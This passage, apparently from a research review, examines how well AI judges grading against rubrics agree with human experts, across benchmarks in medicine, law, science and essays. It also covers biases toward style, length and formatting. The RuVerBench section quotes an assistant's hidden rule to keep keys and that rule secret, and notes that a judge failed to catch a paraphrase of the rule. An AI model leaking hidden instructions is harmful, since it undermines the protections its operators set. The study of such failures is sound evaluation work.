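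The classifier's success doesn't show that Qwen ignored the answers, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. For example, most medical answers advise seeing a doctor, but few give the correct dose of a second-choice drug. Even a perfect judge would therefore give predictable verdicts.

Bagaria and colleagues recognised this problem and tested the judge directly. For each of 493 criteria, they had another model write one answer that met the criterion and one that violated it. Qwen gave the right verdict on both answers in only 37.7% of cases. It got both wrong in 17.8%, and in the rest it gave the two answers the same verdict. Tossing a coin for each answer would get both right 25% of the time. Overall, Qwen's verdict was "yes" for 59% of the answers written to meet the criterion and 40% of those written to violate it.

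In a second test, the answer stayed the same and the criterion changed to its opposite. Qwen's verdict changed as expected in only 16.8% of cases for answers by Gemma and 32.2% for answers by Llama. These figures are harder to interpret, because in most of the remaining cases Qwen's verdict was "no" for both versions, which can be correct. For example, an answer that doesn't mention food fails both "tells the patient to take the drug with food" and its reverse, "tells the patient to take it on an empty stomach".

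The first test is stronger evidence that Qwen was a poor judge, though Mistral-7B, which wrote the paired answers, is also small and may have got some of them wrong despite a manual check. The test is weak evidence about better judges. On Zhu's science answers, which had an exact key, Haiku accepted only 10.4% of the missing claims and rejected 0.1% of those present.

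## How well do rubric scores match expert verdicts?

Because each answer contained a known list of claims, Zhu could count Haiku's errors exactly. Medical replies, legal opinions and essays have no such list, so researchers have to compare the judge's scores with experts' verdicts.

How well the scores match depends heavily on what the AI judge has to decide. The best AI judges are about as accurate as trained human annotators at deciding whether an answer meets a single yes-or-no criterion. On ordered scales, such as 1 to 5 for coherence, AI judges agree with one another much more than with people. But on several datasets, the human raters agree with one another no more than they agree with the AI judges.

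### One criterion at a time

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested how reliably AI judges apply single criteria to very long texts. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 pairs of a text and a criterion. In 1,615 pairs, the text is a report by an AI research agent and averages about 7,100 tokens. In the other 843, it is the full record of a coding agent's work, including its commands and failed attempts, and averages 49,400 tokens.

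Two groups of people independently labelled every pair. They agreed on 90.4% of the pairs, and the researchers rechecked the rest to settle the final labels. On the reports, the best of 18 judges was Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, compared with 94.5% for the human annotators. On the coding records, the best judge was GPT-5.4, with 89.4%, compared with 90.5% for the annotators. Smaller models did much worse on the longer texts. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, fell from 88.1% on the reports to 71.6% on the coding records.

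The human accuracy figures depend almost entirely on how often the two groups agreed. Where they agreed, both count as right, and where they disagreed, which was 9.6% of the time, exactly one matches the final label. Their average accuracy therefore had to be about 100 − 9.6/2 = 95.2% before any adjustment for balance, even if they shared many mistakes. A judge that correctly disagreed with both groups would be marked wrong.

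In one RuVerBench example, a judge misapplied a clear criterion. An assistant had hidden instructions not to reveal secret keys and not to mention this rule. When a user asked for a key, the assistant refused and cited the rule as its reason. The criterion prohibited quoting or paraphrasing the hidden instructions, but the judge passed the response because the assistant hadn't revealed the key, which was a different requirement.

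RuVerBench probably overstates judges' performance a little, because Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to check. One of these required the "most up-to-date" information without giving a date.

*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead selected criteria that are hard for models to judge. Four models graded chatbot responses against whole checklists, and Pan and colleagues discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The same models then judged the remaining criteria one at a time. If they now agreed on a criterion, it went into an easy set of 2,034. If they still disagreed, two other judges, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the four models' reasons and gave their own verdicts. Where those two agreed, their verdict became the label and the criterion went into a hard set of 1,452.

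GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 84.4% on the easy set but 56.0% on the hard set, where guessing would get 50%. On the hard set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 55.7% and o3 got the highest score, 84.8%, but o3 had helped to set the labels, so its high agreement with them is expected. When people checked 160 labels from both sets, they agreed with 85% of them (kappa 0.70), so some of the judges' apparent errors are probably errors in the labels.

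These low scores cover only the criteria that the models disagreed on, which are a minority. In a separate check, when all four models agreed, their verdict matched the human label 96.6% of the time. A good judge's verdict is therefore reliable for most criteria, but on a rubric with 20 criteria, even a judge with 95% accuracy will make about one mistake per answer on average. How much that mistake matters depends on the weight of the criterion.

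### Nine panels of human ratings

In autumn 2026, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch) compared four judges on 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion. The pairs came from seven public benchmarks with human ratings, divided into nine panels. Three of the judges were cheap language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The fourth, Jev, is a "decision model", which gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no reasons. Rao and Callison-Burch later added a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, and analysed it separately.

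Two of the panels use yes-or-no criteria. The four main judges matched the human labels on 76% to 81% of the criteria for chemistry exam answers, and on 70% to 80% of those for medical replies from HealthBench. The other seven panels mostly use ordered levels. For these, the human label is the raters' average score, rounded to the nearest level. The table gives the average quadratic weighted kappas. The last column compares each rater with the rounded average of the others.

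| Panel | Judges with one another | Judges with the human label | One rater with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE, essays by English learners | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| FED, single turns of a dialogue | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| FED, whole dialogues | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| HelpSteer2, replies by an assistant | 0.66 | 0.31 | not available |
| LFQA, long answers to questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
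| USR, replies about a topic | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| USR, replies in character | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

On all seven panels, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human label. But on four of the six panels with a human baseline, they agreed with the label more than a typical rater agreed with the other raters.

Noisy labels alone could produce both results. Suppose judges' scores and human labels both reflect the real quality of a text, plus independent errors. If each judge's scores correlate at 0.8 with real quality and the labels correlate with it at 0.5, then two judges' scores correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other and at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 with the labels. The judges would seem to share a bias, when the gap actually came from noise in the labels. Weighted kappa behaves roughly the same way.

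Noise is a poor explanation for the mismatch on the learners' essays, though, because the human raters agreed with one another fairly well. Of the human labels, 36.3% were at level 4 or 5, but none of the main judges gave more than 4.2% of their scores at those levels. These judges matched the label exactly on only 13% to 30% of the essay scores, compared with 51% for a typical rater. Nearly half of the labels were exactly halfway between two levels before being rounded up, which made the judges look somewhat harsher than they were.

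Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions missing from the judges' rubrics. The judges read criteria that the researchers had written for the study, while the raters had each benchmark's own instructions. The explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it by giving the judges the original instructions or sample essays. The explanation also doesn't account for the Decider, which matched 51.0% of the essay labels in one of its formats.

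On HelpSteer2, a program that gives every reply the same level matches the human label 60.0% of the time, while the four main judges matched it 39% to 55% of the time. But the program's weighted kappa would be 0, and the judges' averaged 0.31, so the judges did detect differences between replies, even though they often chose the wrong level. The Decider did better than the program, at 63.1%, but its training data included labels from HelpSteer2.

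For the long answers, knowing only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote an answer is enough to predict 68.1% of the labels, and no judge did significantly better. A judge could therefore look fairly accurate on this panel by recognising a chatbot's style.

### Judges make the same mistakes

Rao and Callison-Burch also examined whether judges make errors on the same texts. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven panels, 84 in all, and checked the three language models' verdicts on those texts. The models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%).

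Some of these errors would be repeated by chance, since two harsh judges will often both give a 2 where the label is a 3. So the study calculated how often each language model gave the same wrong answer on other texts with the same criterion and label. At those rates, 50.3% of the verdicts would be expected to repeat Jev's errors. The Decider's confident errors showed a similar but weaker pattern, with 86.5% repeated compared with an expected 47.9%.

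An "error" here is any difference from the human label, which may itself be wrong. On the six panels with several raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors concerned texts on which the raters had disagreed. On the other ten, the raters were unanimous. Shared training data, overly literal reading of the criteria and the missing conventions could all contribute, but the study can't separate their effects.

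Shared errors limit how much combining judges can help. In a cascade, a cheap judge answers first and passes its uncertain cases to a more expensive one. This improves accuracy only if the expensive judge is right where the cheap one is wrong. Cascades that started with Jev and used the cheap language models as backup beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when Rao and Callison-Burch used the human labels to choose the cut-off. Taking the median of several judges' scores never clearly beat the most accurate judge.

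More expensive language models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors. If the labels are right, checking one judge against another, even a stronger one, would miss most of these mistakes.

Jev is at least a cheap substitute for a language model. It was significantly less accurate in only 4 of 27 comparisons, and the language models cost 29 to 325 times as much.

### Medicine, law and research

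Professional work tests expert judgment better, since the graders are doctors, lawyers or scientists. HealthBench has 34 "consensus" criteria, which apply to many conversations. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how to grade legal answers, reports that GPT-4.1 matched physicians' verdicts on these criteria about as well as the physicians matched one another's. HealthBench's developers had refined the criteria for their grader, so a different judge or a less refined rubric may do worse.

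Legal experts disagree a lot when they grade the same work. Nagl describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, while the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. In a German study, 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 mock-exam answers on a scale from 0 to 18, and the highest and lowest grades for an answer were 6.47 points apart on average.

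Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) took this disagreement into account in *BenGER* when they validated a judge for German legal cases. For each of 15 cases, they used one solution by a person, one by a person with AI help and one by a language model, for a total of 45. Three reviewers graded each solution without knowing who or what had written it. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, compared each solution with an expert's reference solution and graded it with the same rubric as the reviewers, which had ten general criteria such as issue identification and legal grounding.

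The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the average of the three reviewers' scores. Its overall average was within 0.01 points of the reviewers' on the 100-point scale, whereas most judges in Sunkavalli's essay audit were harsher than people. For individual solutions, it was off by an average of 10.8 points, and its kappa with the reviewers on passing or failing was 0.60. The three reviewers' scores for the same solution were typically spread over 23.9 points.

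The judge did less well on solutions by language models, where the correlation was 0.64. This is a serious limitation because most benchmarks use AI judges to grade this kind of text. The judge also disagreed with the reviewers more often when a solution took a different approach from the reference solution.

*LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), one of two Chinese benchmarks that use task-specific rubrics, contains 649 legal questions. Legal experts wrote 12,337 yes-or-no criteria for them, worth between −10 and 10 points each. Each criterion tests one thing, so citing a law and applying it to the facts are separate items. According to Nagl, the judge's verdicts on these items had a kappa of 0.59 with experts on a sample of 50 questions, and its ranking of the tested models had a Kendall correlation of 0.80 with theirs. A ranking can be more accurate than the individual verdicts because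 many of the errors cancel out when a program adds up hundreds of items.

PLawBench has about 12,500 criteria for practical legal work such as client consultations and drafting. Some combine several requirements, which makes them harder to judge as met or unmet. Nagl reports correlations of 0.72 to 0.86 between the judge and the experts, depending on the type of task.

All these figures are averages, and a judge can match experts well on average but miss the error that matters most. Nagl describes a Polish study in which an AI judge graded three model-written rulings for a professional exam. The judge had the examining committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, and gave the rulings 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. Three rulings can't show how common this is, but they show that the right rubric and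 the right answer don't always lead a judge to the experts' verdict.

Scientific plans are even harder to grade, because nobody knows whether a plan works until someone carries it out. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had 25 machine-learning experts compare pairs of research plans for 100 goals, with three experts for each goal. Three language models, including GPT-5, did the same task under the same guidelines. Agreement between the models' majority verdict and the experts' consensus had a kappa of only 0.30.

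Goel and colleagues take this to mean that the models' grades are noisy for individual plans but useful in aggregate. The experts' verdicts may be just as noisy. They preferred the newly trained model's plan 70% of the time. If each of three experts had independently had a 70% chance of preferring it on every goal, they would have been unanimous on about 37% of the goals (0.7³ + 0.3³). They were unanimous on 33 of the 100. Ties may have lowered this number, but there is little sign here that the experts agreed about which particular plans were better.

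### Are the comparisons fair?

The table below collects these results. It also includes PRBench and Legal Research Bench, a set of American legal questions that Nagl's survey covers. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) and *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) are added because they raise the question of which people should set the standard. In the table, κ is Cohen's kappa, α is Krippendorff's alpha and r is Pearson correlation.

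| Study | Task | Rubric | Judge | Human standard | Judge's agreement | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Research reports | Task-specific, yes or no | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Labels by two groups, with disputes settled | 94.7% balanced accuracy | 94.5% |
| Peng and colleagues | Coding records | Yes or no | GPT-5.4 | Labels by two groups, with disputes settled | 89.4% balanced accuracy | 90.5% |
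| Pan and colleagues, hard set | Following instructions | Task-specific, yes or no | GPT-4o | None; models set the labels | 56.0% balanced accuracy | None |
| PRBench | Professional questions | Yes or no | Best of several | Individual experts | κ 0.605 | κ 0.589 |
| HealthBench | Medical replies | 34 shared criteria, yes or no | GPT-4.1 | Physicians | Within the physicians' range | Physicians with one another |
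| Legal Research Bench | Legal research | Task-specific, yes or no | Models from three companies | Majority of three attorneys | κ 0.71 to 0.73 | κ 0.64 |
| LexRubric | Chinese legal questions | Task-specific, yes or no | AI judge | Experts | κ 0.59 | Not reported |
| PLawBench | Chinese legal practice | Task-specific items | AI judge | At least three experts | r 0.72 to 0.86 | r 0.84 to 0.88 |
| BenGER | German legal cases | Ten general criteria and a reference solution | GPT-5.4-mini | Average of three reviewers | r 0.76 | Single-reviewer reliability 0.63 |
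| Rao and Callison-Burch | Essays, dialogues and answers | General criteria with ordered levels | Jev and three language models | Rounded average of the raters | Weighted κ 0.18 to 0.53 | Weighted κ 0.29 to 0.52 |
| Goel and colleagues | Research plans | General criteria | Majority of three models | Consensus of three experts | κ 0.30 | Not reported |
| Haldar and colleagues | News summaries | Four general criteria with level descriptions | Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 | Median of three experts | α −0.38 to 0.65 | α 0.42 to 0.75 |
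| Akarajaradwong and colleagues | Thai bar exam | Official grading scale and model answer | Three leading models | Individual examiners | r 0.52 to 0.76 | Average r 0.60 |

As Nagl points out, the last two columns often compare the judge with the average or majority of a panel, but each human with only one other human. Agreeing with a panel is easier because panels are more reliable than individuals. This may help explain why several rows seem to show a judge beating human experts.

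Legal Research Bench shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally common and that each attorney is right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. Two attorneys then agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, for a kappa of 0.64, the same as the real attorneys had. The majority of three such attorneys is right 97.2% of the time. A fourth, equally accurate attorney would agree with that majority 0.9 × 0.972 + 0.1 × 0.028 = 87.8% of the time, for a kappa of 0.76. On these assumptions, the judges' kappa of 0.71 to 0.73 is slightly worse than another attorney's would be, even though it is higher than the 0.64 between attorneys.

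There is a similar formula for scores. If two reviewers' scores have a correlation of $\rho$, the correlation between a new reviewer and the average of $k$ others is

$$r = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/k}}$$

For BenGER, the reliability of a single reviewer was 0.63. Using this as $\rho$, with $k = 3$, gives an expected correlation of 0.73 for a fourth reviewer. The judge's 0.76 is close to that, although comparing it directly with 0.63 would make the judge look much better than a reviewer. The real figure for a fourth reviewer might be a little higher than 0.73, because the reliability statistic also falls when some reviewers score more harshly than others, which a correlation ignores.

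Human baselines can also make the comparison unfair to the AI judge. PLawBench compares each expert with the average of the experts. If that average includes the expert's own score, the expert is partly being compared with themselves. For example, if three experts' scores correlate at 0.6 with one another, each expert would correlate at 0.86 with the group's average, while an outside judge who also correlates at 0.6 with each expert would reach only 0.70. RuVerBench's human baseline has the same flaw, since the annotators' own labels decided most of the answers they are scored against.

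PRBench's comparison is fairer because it measures both the judge and the experts against individual experts. The nine-panel study is nearly as fair. It compares a rater with the average of the other raters and a judge with the average of all the raters, which gives the judge only a small advantage.

BenGER also tested whether a judge could replace a reviewer, by leaving out one reviewer at a time and checking whether the judge or that reviewer was closer to the remaining ones, with a small allowance in the judge's favour. On the solutions by people, GPT-5.4-mini matched or beat three of the five reviewers, which was enough to pass. On solutions by language models, neither it nor any of the five other judges that Nagl and colleagues tried matched a single reviewer. Neither result is firm, because each reviewer had graded at most 21 solutions and the 95% confidence interval for the share of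 reviewers that the judge could replace ran from 0.15 to 0.95.

### Which humans count?

How good a judge looks may also depend on which people provide the standard. In a November 2026 paper, Haldar and colleagues used the news summaries in SummEval. Three experts in summarisation and five crowd workers had rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The table compares each group or judge with the median of the experts' ratings, using Krippendorff's alpha. The "one expert" column compares each expert with the other two.

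| Criterion | One expert | Crowd workers | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.75 | −0.35 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Fluency | 0.57 | −0.39 | −0.38 | −0.19 |
| Relevance | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The crowd workers' median rating barely predicts the experts' ratings, and on two criteria the agreement is worse than chance. Yet the crowd workers agreed with one another fairly well. SummEval reports an alpha of 0.49 for them, compared with 0.41 for the experts in their first round. The experts reached 0.71 only after a second round to correct their ratings. After the first round, someone choosing the human standard by how well the raters agreed with one another might have picked the crowd workers, and then concluded that the AI judges were poor.

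Both judges did far better than the crowd workers on three of the criteria, and slightly better than a typical expert on relevance. The exception was fluency, where the experts gave 86% of the summaries a 5, but Gemma 3 matched their rating on only 13% of them and Qwen 3.5 on 25%, mostly because the judges were harsher.

All the summaries are in lower case, and the definition of fluency mentions capitalisation errors. The experts had the same definition as the AI judges but evidently didn't mark the summaries down for this. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect a similar kind of unwritten convention in their essays. The judges' rankings still correlate positively with the experts', at 0.25 and 0.30, so much of the disagreement is about where on the scale the summaries belong.

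Haldar and colleagues then studied the judges' activations, the long lists of numbers a language model computes as it processes a prompt. They recorded the activations just before the judge gave its score. Using 1,280 of the summaries, they trained probes, which are simple statistical models, to predict the experts' ratings from a few dozen features of the activations. They tested the probes on the other 320 summaries.

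The probes agreed with the experts better than the judges' own scores did in seven of the eight combinations of judge and criterion. On fluency, alpha rose from −0.42 to 0.56 for Gemma 3 and from −0.11 to 0.60 for Qwen 3.5. The exception was Gemma 3 on consistency, where the judge's own scores agreed better with the experts. The improvements on relevance were small enough to be due to chance.

The probes had an advantage because they learned from the experts' ratings, which the judges never saw. Haldar and colleagues therefore trained a model on those ratings to adjust the judges' output. This helped, but less than using the activations. The training and test data both contained summaries of the same articles by the same 16 systems, so a probe might have learned to recognise a system instead of good writing, though simple text statistics predicted the ratings badly. The results suggest that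 a judge may have the relevant information even when it agrees poorly with experts, but they don't show that it uses this information when it scores.

Even qualified experts can have incompatible standards. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council grade 15 answers to three bar-exam questions. They gave 26 AI judges the same question, official grading regulation, model answer and candidate's answer. On two of the questions, the examiners agreed with one another as well as three leading AI judges did, with an alpha (a measure of agreement) of 0.75 for both groups. On the other question, the examiners' alpha was −0.34 and the three AI judges' was 0.68.

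The examiners disagreed about three answers that reached the right conclusion but left out the section of the law that decided the case. Under the regulation, a correct conclusion earns at most 1 point with "unusable" reasoning and 7 or 8 points with "good" reasoning, but the regulation doesn't specify how to treat a missing section. One examiner gave the three answers 1, 1 and 2 points, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. The three leading AI judges all mentioned the missing section in their comments but still gave 5.5 to 7 points, so they deducted less for it than the strict examiner did.

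Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that 22 of the 26 judges sided with the majority of the examiners and that none reproduced the minority view. The first conclusion is less certain than the second because they counted a judge as siding with the majority if it gave the three answers an average of at least 5 points. The examiners' nine scores average 5.06, so a judge midway between the strict examiner and the other two would also have counted. Both conclusions rest on three answers to one question, so they may not hold for other gaps in a rubric.

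The study does identify a problem with choosing the judges that agree best with a panel's average. Researchers who do this will tend to reject any judge that shares the minority's view, even if that view is legally defensible. The chosen judges may then agree closely with one another because they all fill a gap in the rubric in the same way. Experts' rubric scores are also not always the best record of what they think. Nagl reports that in JudgmentBench, attorneys put legal answers in almost exactly the intended order of quality when they compared them in pairs, but their rubric scores barely reflected that order.

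## Can good style make up for a wrong answer?

Even a judge that agrees well with experts on average may score a fluent, well-organised wrong answer above a correct but badly written one. This could happen in three ways. The rubric may let high scores for presentation offset a low score for accuracy. The judge may lack the right answer and so miss the error. Or the good writing may lead the judge to give a higher score for accuracy.

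### Trading accuracy for polish

Suppose the question is whether a fair coin that has landed heads five times in a row is more likely to land tails next. Answer A is correct but terse: "No. Flips independent, p = 1/2, history irrelevant." Answer B is three well-written paragraphs with a false conclusion, that tails is now more likely because the results have to balance out. It also includes two true claims, that heads and tails are equally likely for a fair coin and that the share of heads gets close to a half in the long run.

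These are invented scores on the 1-to-20 scale that the debate system D3 uses:

| Criterion | Answer A (correct, terse) | Answer B (wrong, polished) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 17 | 17 |
| Accuracy | 18 | 9 |
| Depth | 11 | 17 |
| Clarity | 12 | 18 |
| Total | 58 | 61 |

Answer B, which is wrong, wins by three points. Its 9 for accuracy is defensible because most of its claims are true. But a judge that gives a 9 for this reason has already let true claims make up for a false conclusion within a single criterion.

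With equal weights, a point of clarity is worth as much as a point of accuracy. Answer B is 12 points ahead on depth and clarity together, and 9 points behind on accuracy. If accuracy has a weight of $w$ and the other criteria keep a weight of 1, answer A wins when

$$40 + 18w > 52 + 9w, \quad \text{that is,} \quad w > \tfrac{4}{3}$$

If accuracy has a weight of 2, for example, answer A wins by 76 to 70. A pass mark of 10 for accuracy also reverses the result, because answer B then fails whatever its total. A single low score matters more when the scores are multiplied than when they are added, but answer B still wins here, by 46,818 to 40,392.

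Some human exams have a rule that prevents good style from making up for a wrong answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) reports that candidates for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes about public contracts, must write a judgment that scores at least 50 out of 100 points and contains no "cardinal errors".

A higher weight or a pass mark helps only if the accuracy score is roughly right. If the judge gave answer B an accuracy score of 13, B would clear a pass mark of 10, and answer A would win only if accuracy had a weight above 2.4. If B scored 5 instead, A would win by a point even with equal weights. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the judge notices an error and how many points it deducts.

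### Judging without the answer

A judge often needs to know the right answer to notice an error. In the small mathematics test by Zheng and colleagues, giving GPT-4 a reference answer prevented most of its grading mistakes.

*No Free Labels* looked at the same problem with more data: 1,200 language model responses that human annotators had labelled. Some of its questions are about finance, such as how the cost, equity and consolidation methods of reporting a stake in another company differ. Someone who doesn't know accounting would struggle to tell a correct answer from a confident wrong one. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the paper, judges did poorly on questions they couldn't answer themselves, and they agreed with the annotators much more when given reference answers written by people.

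Those questions may be hard to grade for reasons other than being hard to answer, which might explain the poor results. The improvement from reference answers is better evidence because a reference changes what the judge knows but not the question or the response.

A judge's average accuracy can make this problem look less serious than it is. Suppose a judge can solve 80 of 100 questions, and the model it grades gets 70 right. If both find the same questions hard, the 20 that the judge can't solve are all among the 30 that the model got wrong. The judge then knows the right answer to only 10 of those 30.

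Reference answers help because judges defer to them, which is a risk if the reference is wrong. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, tested this with five models from late 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models marked GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 physics questions from school exams and university textbooks. They marked without a solution, with the official solution, and with a false one.

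The official solutions reduced the models' errors and brought their ranking of the answers closer to the human markers' ranking. The false solutions made the marks less accurate but left the ranking intact. The models seem to have used their own knowledge of physics as well, because if they had only compared each answer with the false solution, they would have rejected correct and incorrect answers alike and ranked them poorly. *Judging Against the Reference* examines the opposite case, in which a judge's own knowledge keeps it from following a reference that it should follow.

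A reference can also be correct but incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites earlier evidence that judges without a reference tend to give wrong answers too much credit, but it reports that judges given only a reference score correct answers low when the reference omits them. If the question asks for a city on the Danube and the reference lists Vienna and Budapest, a judge may reject Belgrade. Averaging several judges' scores doesn't help, because they all use the same incomplete list.

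### Same content, different style

To find out whether style affects a score, researchers can rewrite an answer without changing its content. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) gives a precise standard. If $T$ is a rewrite that preserves the facts and logic of an answer, $x$ is what the judge reads and $s$ is its score, an unbiased judge satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[s(T(x))] = \mathbb{E}[s(x)]$$

so the rewrite makes no difference to the score on average. The paper's rewrites change an answer's tone, confidence, attribution or metadata, or pad it with a few explanatory phrases. It also identifies a direction in the judge's activations along which the resulting bias concentrates.

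*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured how formatting and length affected five judges from 2024 and 2025. In the formatting test, each judge compared two answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold type, so the right verdict was always a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred markdown, minus the share in which it preferred plain prose. A neutral judge scores 0, and one that always chooses markdown scores 1. The length test worked the same way, with 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but contained no new facts.

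| Judge | Bias towards markdown | Bias towards the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Headings and lists can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for markdown might be justified, but most of the judges chose it much more often than two human readers did. The two people compared 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four judges 73% to 97%. Two people are too few to say exactly what readers prefer.

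Three of the judges preferred the padded answers, GPT-4o was almost neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the short ones. For another 25 pairs, Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length. Every judge chose the complete version at least 88% of the time, so Claude didn't simply dislike long answers.

A bias score of 0.76 measures how consistently a judge prefers markdown, not how strongly. When two answers have the same content, even a tiny preference can decide every comparison. A judge could therefore score 1 on this test and still never choose a well-formatted wrong answer over a plain correct one.

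### Style against correctness

A better test uses cases where style and correctness conflict. Soumik used 200 comparisons from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one response is clearly better and the other has superficially attractive features. Without a rubric, the five judges gave the right verdict in 67% to 84% of cases. The remaining verdicts include ties as well as wrong choices, so the attractive response didn't win in all of them.

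Soumik also tried a rubric that scored accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and reasoning depth from 1 to 5. It is nearly the same as the generic rubric with four criteria, and it made little difference except to Llama, whose accuracy on LLMBar fell by 8 percentage points. The other judges' accuracy on LLMBar changed by 2 points or less. On 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, the rubric changed agreement with people by between −1.0 and +2.2 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. The judges gave an overall verdict separately from the five scores, so the verdict didn't have to reflect the accuracy score.

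In an older experiment, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (*Style Outweighs Substance*, 2024) directly measured how factual errors affect an AI judge's verdicts. They took a small model's answers to the questions in Arena-Hard Auto and made four altered versions. In one, they changed an important fact in every answer, for example by turning "always" into "never". For the other three, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the answers to be repetitive, as short as possible, or sarcastic, with instructions to keep every factual claim. GPT-4o-mini also judged each answer against one by an early version of GPT-4.

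| Change to every answer | Fall in the model's score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, with no unusual words | 8% |
| One important fact wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic | 96% |

A model's score would fall from 50 to 43.5 with the factual errors, but to 2 with the sarcasm. A large penalty for sarcasm makes sense, because the researchers asked for an "obnoxious and irritating" tone, which users would dislike too. A penalty for brevity that is almost five times the penalty for a major error is much harder to defend.

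Still, these figures don't prove that the judge gave little weight to facts. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model and may not have recognised many of the errors. Making an answer as short as possible may also have removed useful explanation, even if every claim remained.

In the same paper, Feuer and colleagues asked four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for separate scores on five criteria and an overall preference. Across the models being tested, the style score had an average correlation of 0.999 with the overall score, compared with 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness and 0.114 for conciseness. They conclude that the judges gave style more weight than correctness. They may be right, but a correlation can't show which score influenced which. The judges' overall impression of an answer could also have influenced their style scores, which is known as a halo effect.

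The paper also introduced SOS-Bench, short for "Substance Outweighs Style", which combines 19 existing tests of knowledge, safety and instruction following. All of its questions have known answers, so style doesn't affect the score unless a test requires a particular style. The paper reports that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with these measures. One small model ranked above GPT-4 on Arena-Hard Auto with answers that the paper describes as verbose, didactic and blandly polite, a style that models can learn in training.

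None of these experiments measures the accuracy score separately. Soumik recorded the judges' overall verdicts, and altering the answers in the 2024 experiment changed an overall score. A judge might score accuracy correctly and still choose the winner by style.

The German legal benchmark BenGER scores each criterion separately, but its evidence on this question is indirect. The judge's scores for whether a solution reached the correct result had a correlation with the human reviewers' scores of 0.76 on solutions by people and 0.62 on solutions by language models. Nagl and colleagues found drops at least as large for issue identification, knowledge of legal doctrine and depth. The judge may have missed errors in the models' solutions because they were fluently written.

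However, a correlation also falls when the answers differ less in quality. If the judge's errors stayed the same size, the correlation would drop from 0.76 to 0.62 if the standard deviation of quality were about a third smaller for the models' solutions. So the judge may have graded both kinds of solution equally well.

### High marks for three failed judgments

The Polish exam is an example of an AI judge overrating legal writing. In 2025, Karp and colleagues had GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, each write a judgment on the same case. The models worked under the exam's time limit and could search a database of commentary and earlier rulings. The official committee graded the judgments. GPT-4o also graded them, using criteria from the committee's documents and the correct legal analysis.

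| Criterion (maximum) | GPT-4.1, committee | GPT-4.1, AI judge | Claude, committee | Claude, AI judge | Bielik, committee | Bielik, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of the judgment (20) | 18 | 15 | 10 | 18 | 1 | 15 |
| Legal provisions (30) | 0 | 28 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 | 27 | 8 | 27 | 4 | 25 |
| Flow of logic (10) | 7 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Language and style (10) | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
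| Total (100) | 37 | 88 | 30 | 90 | 8 | 85 |

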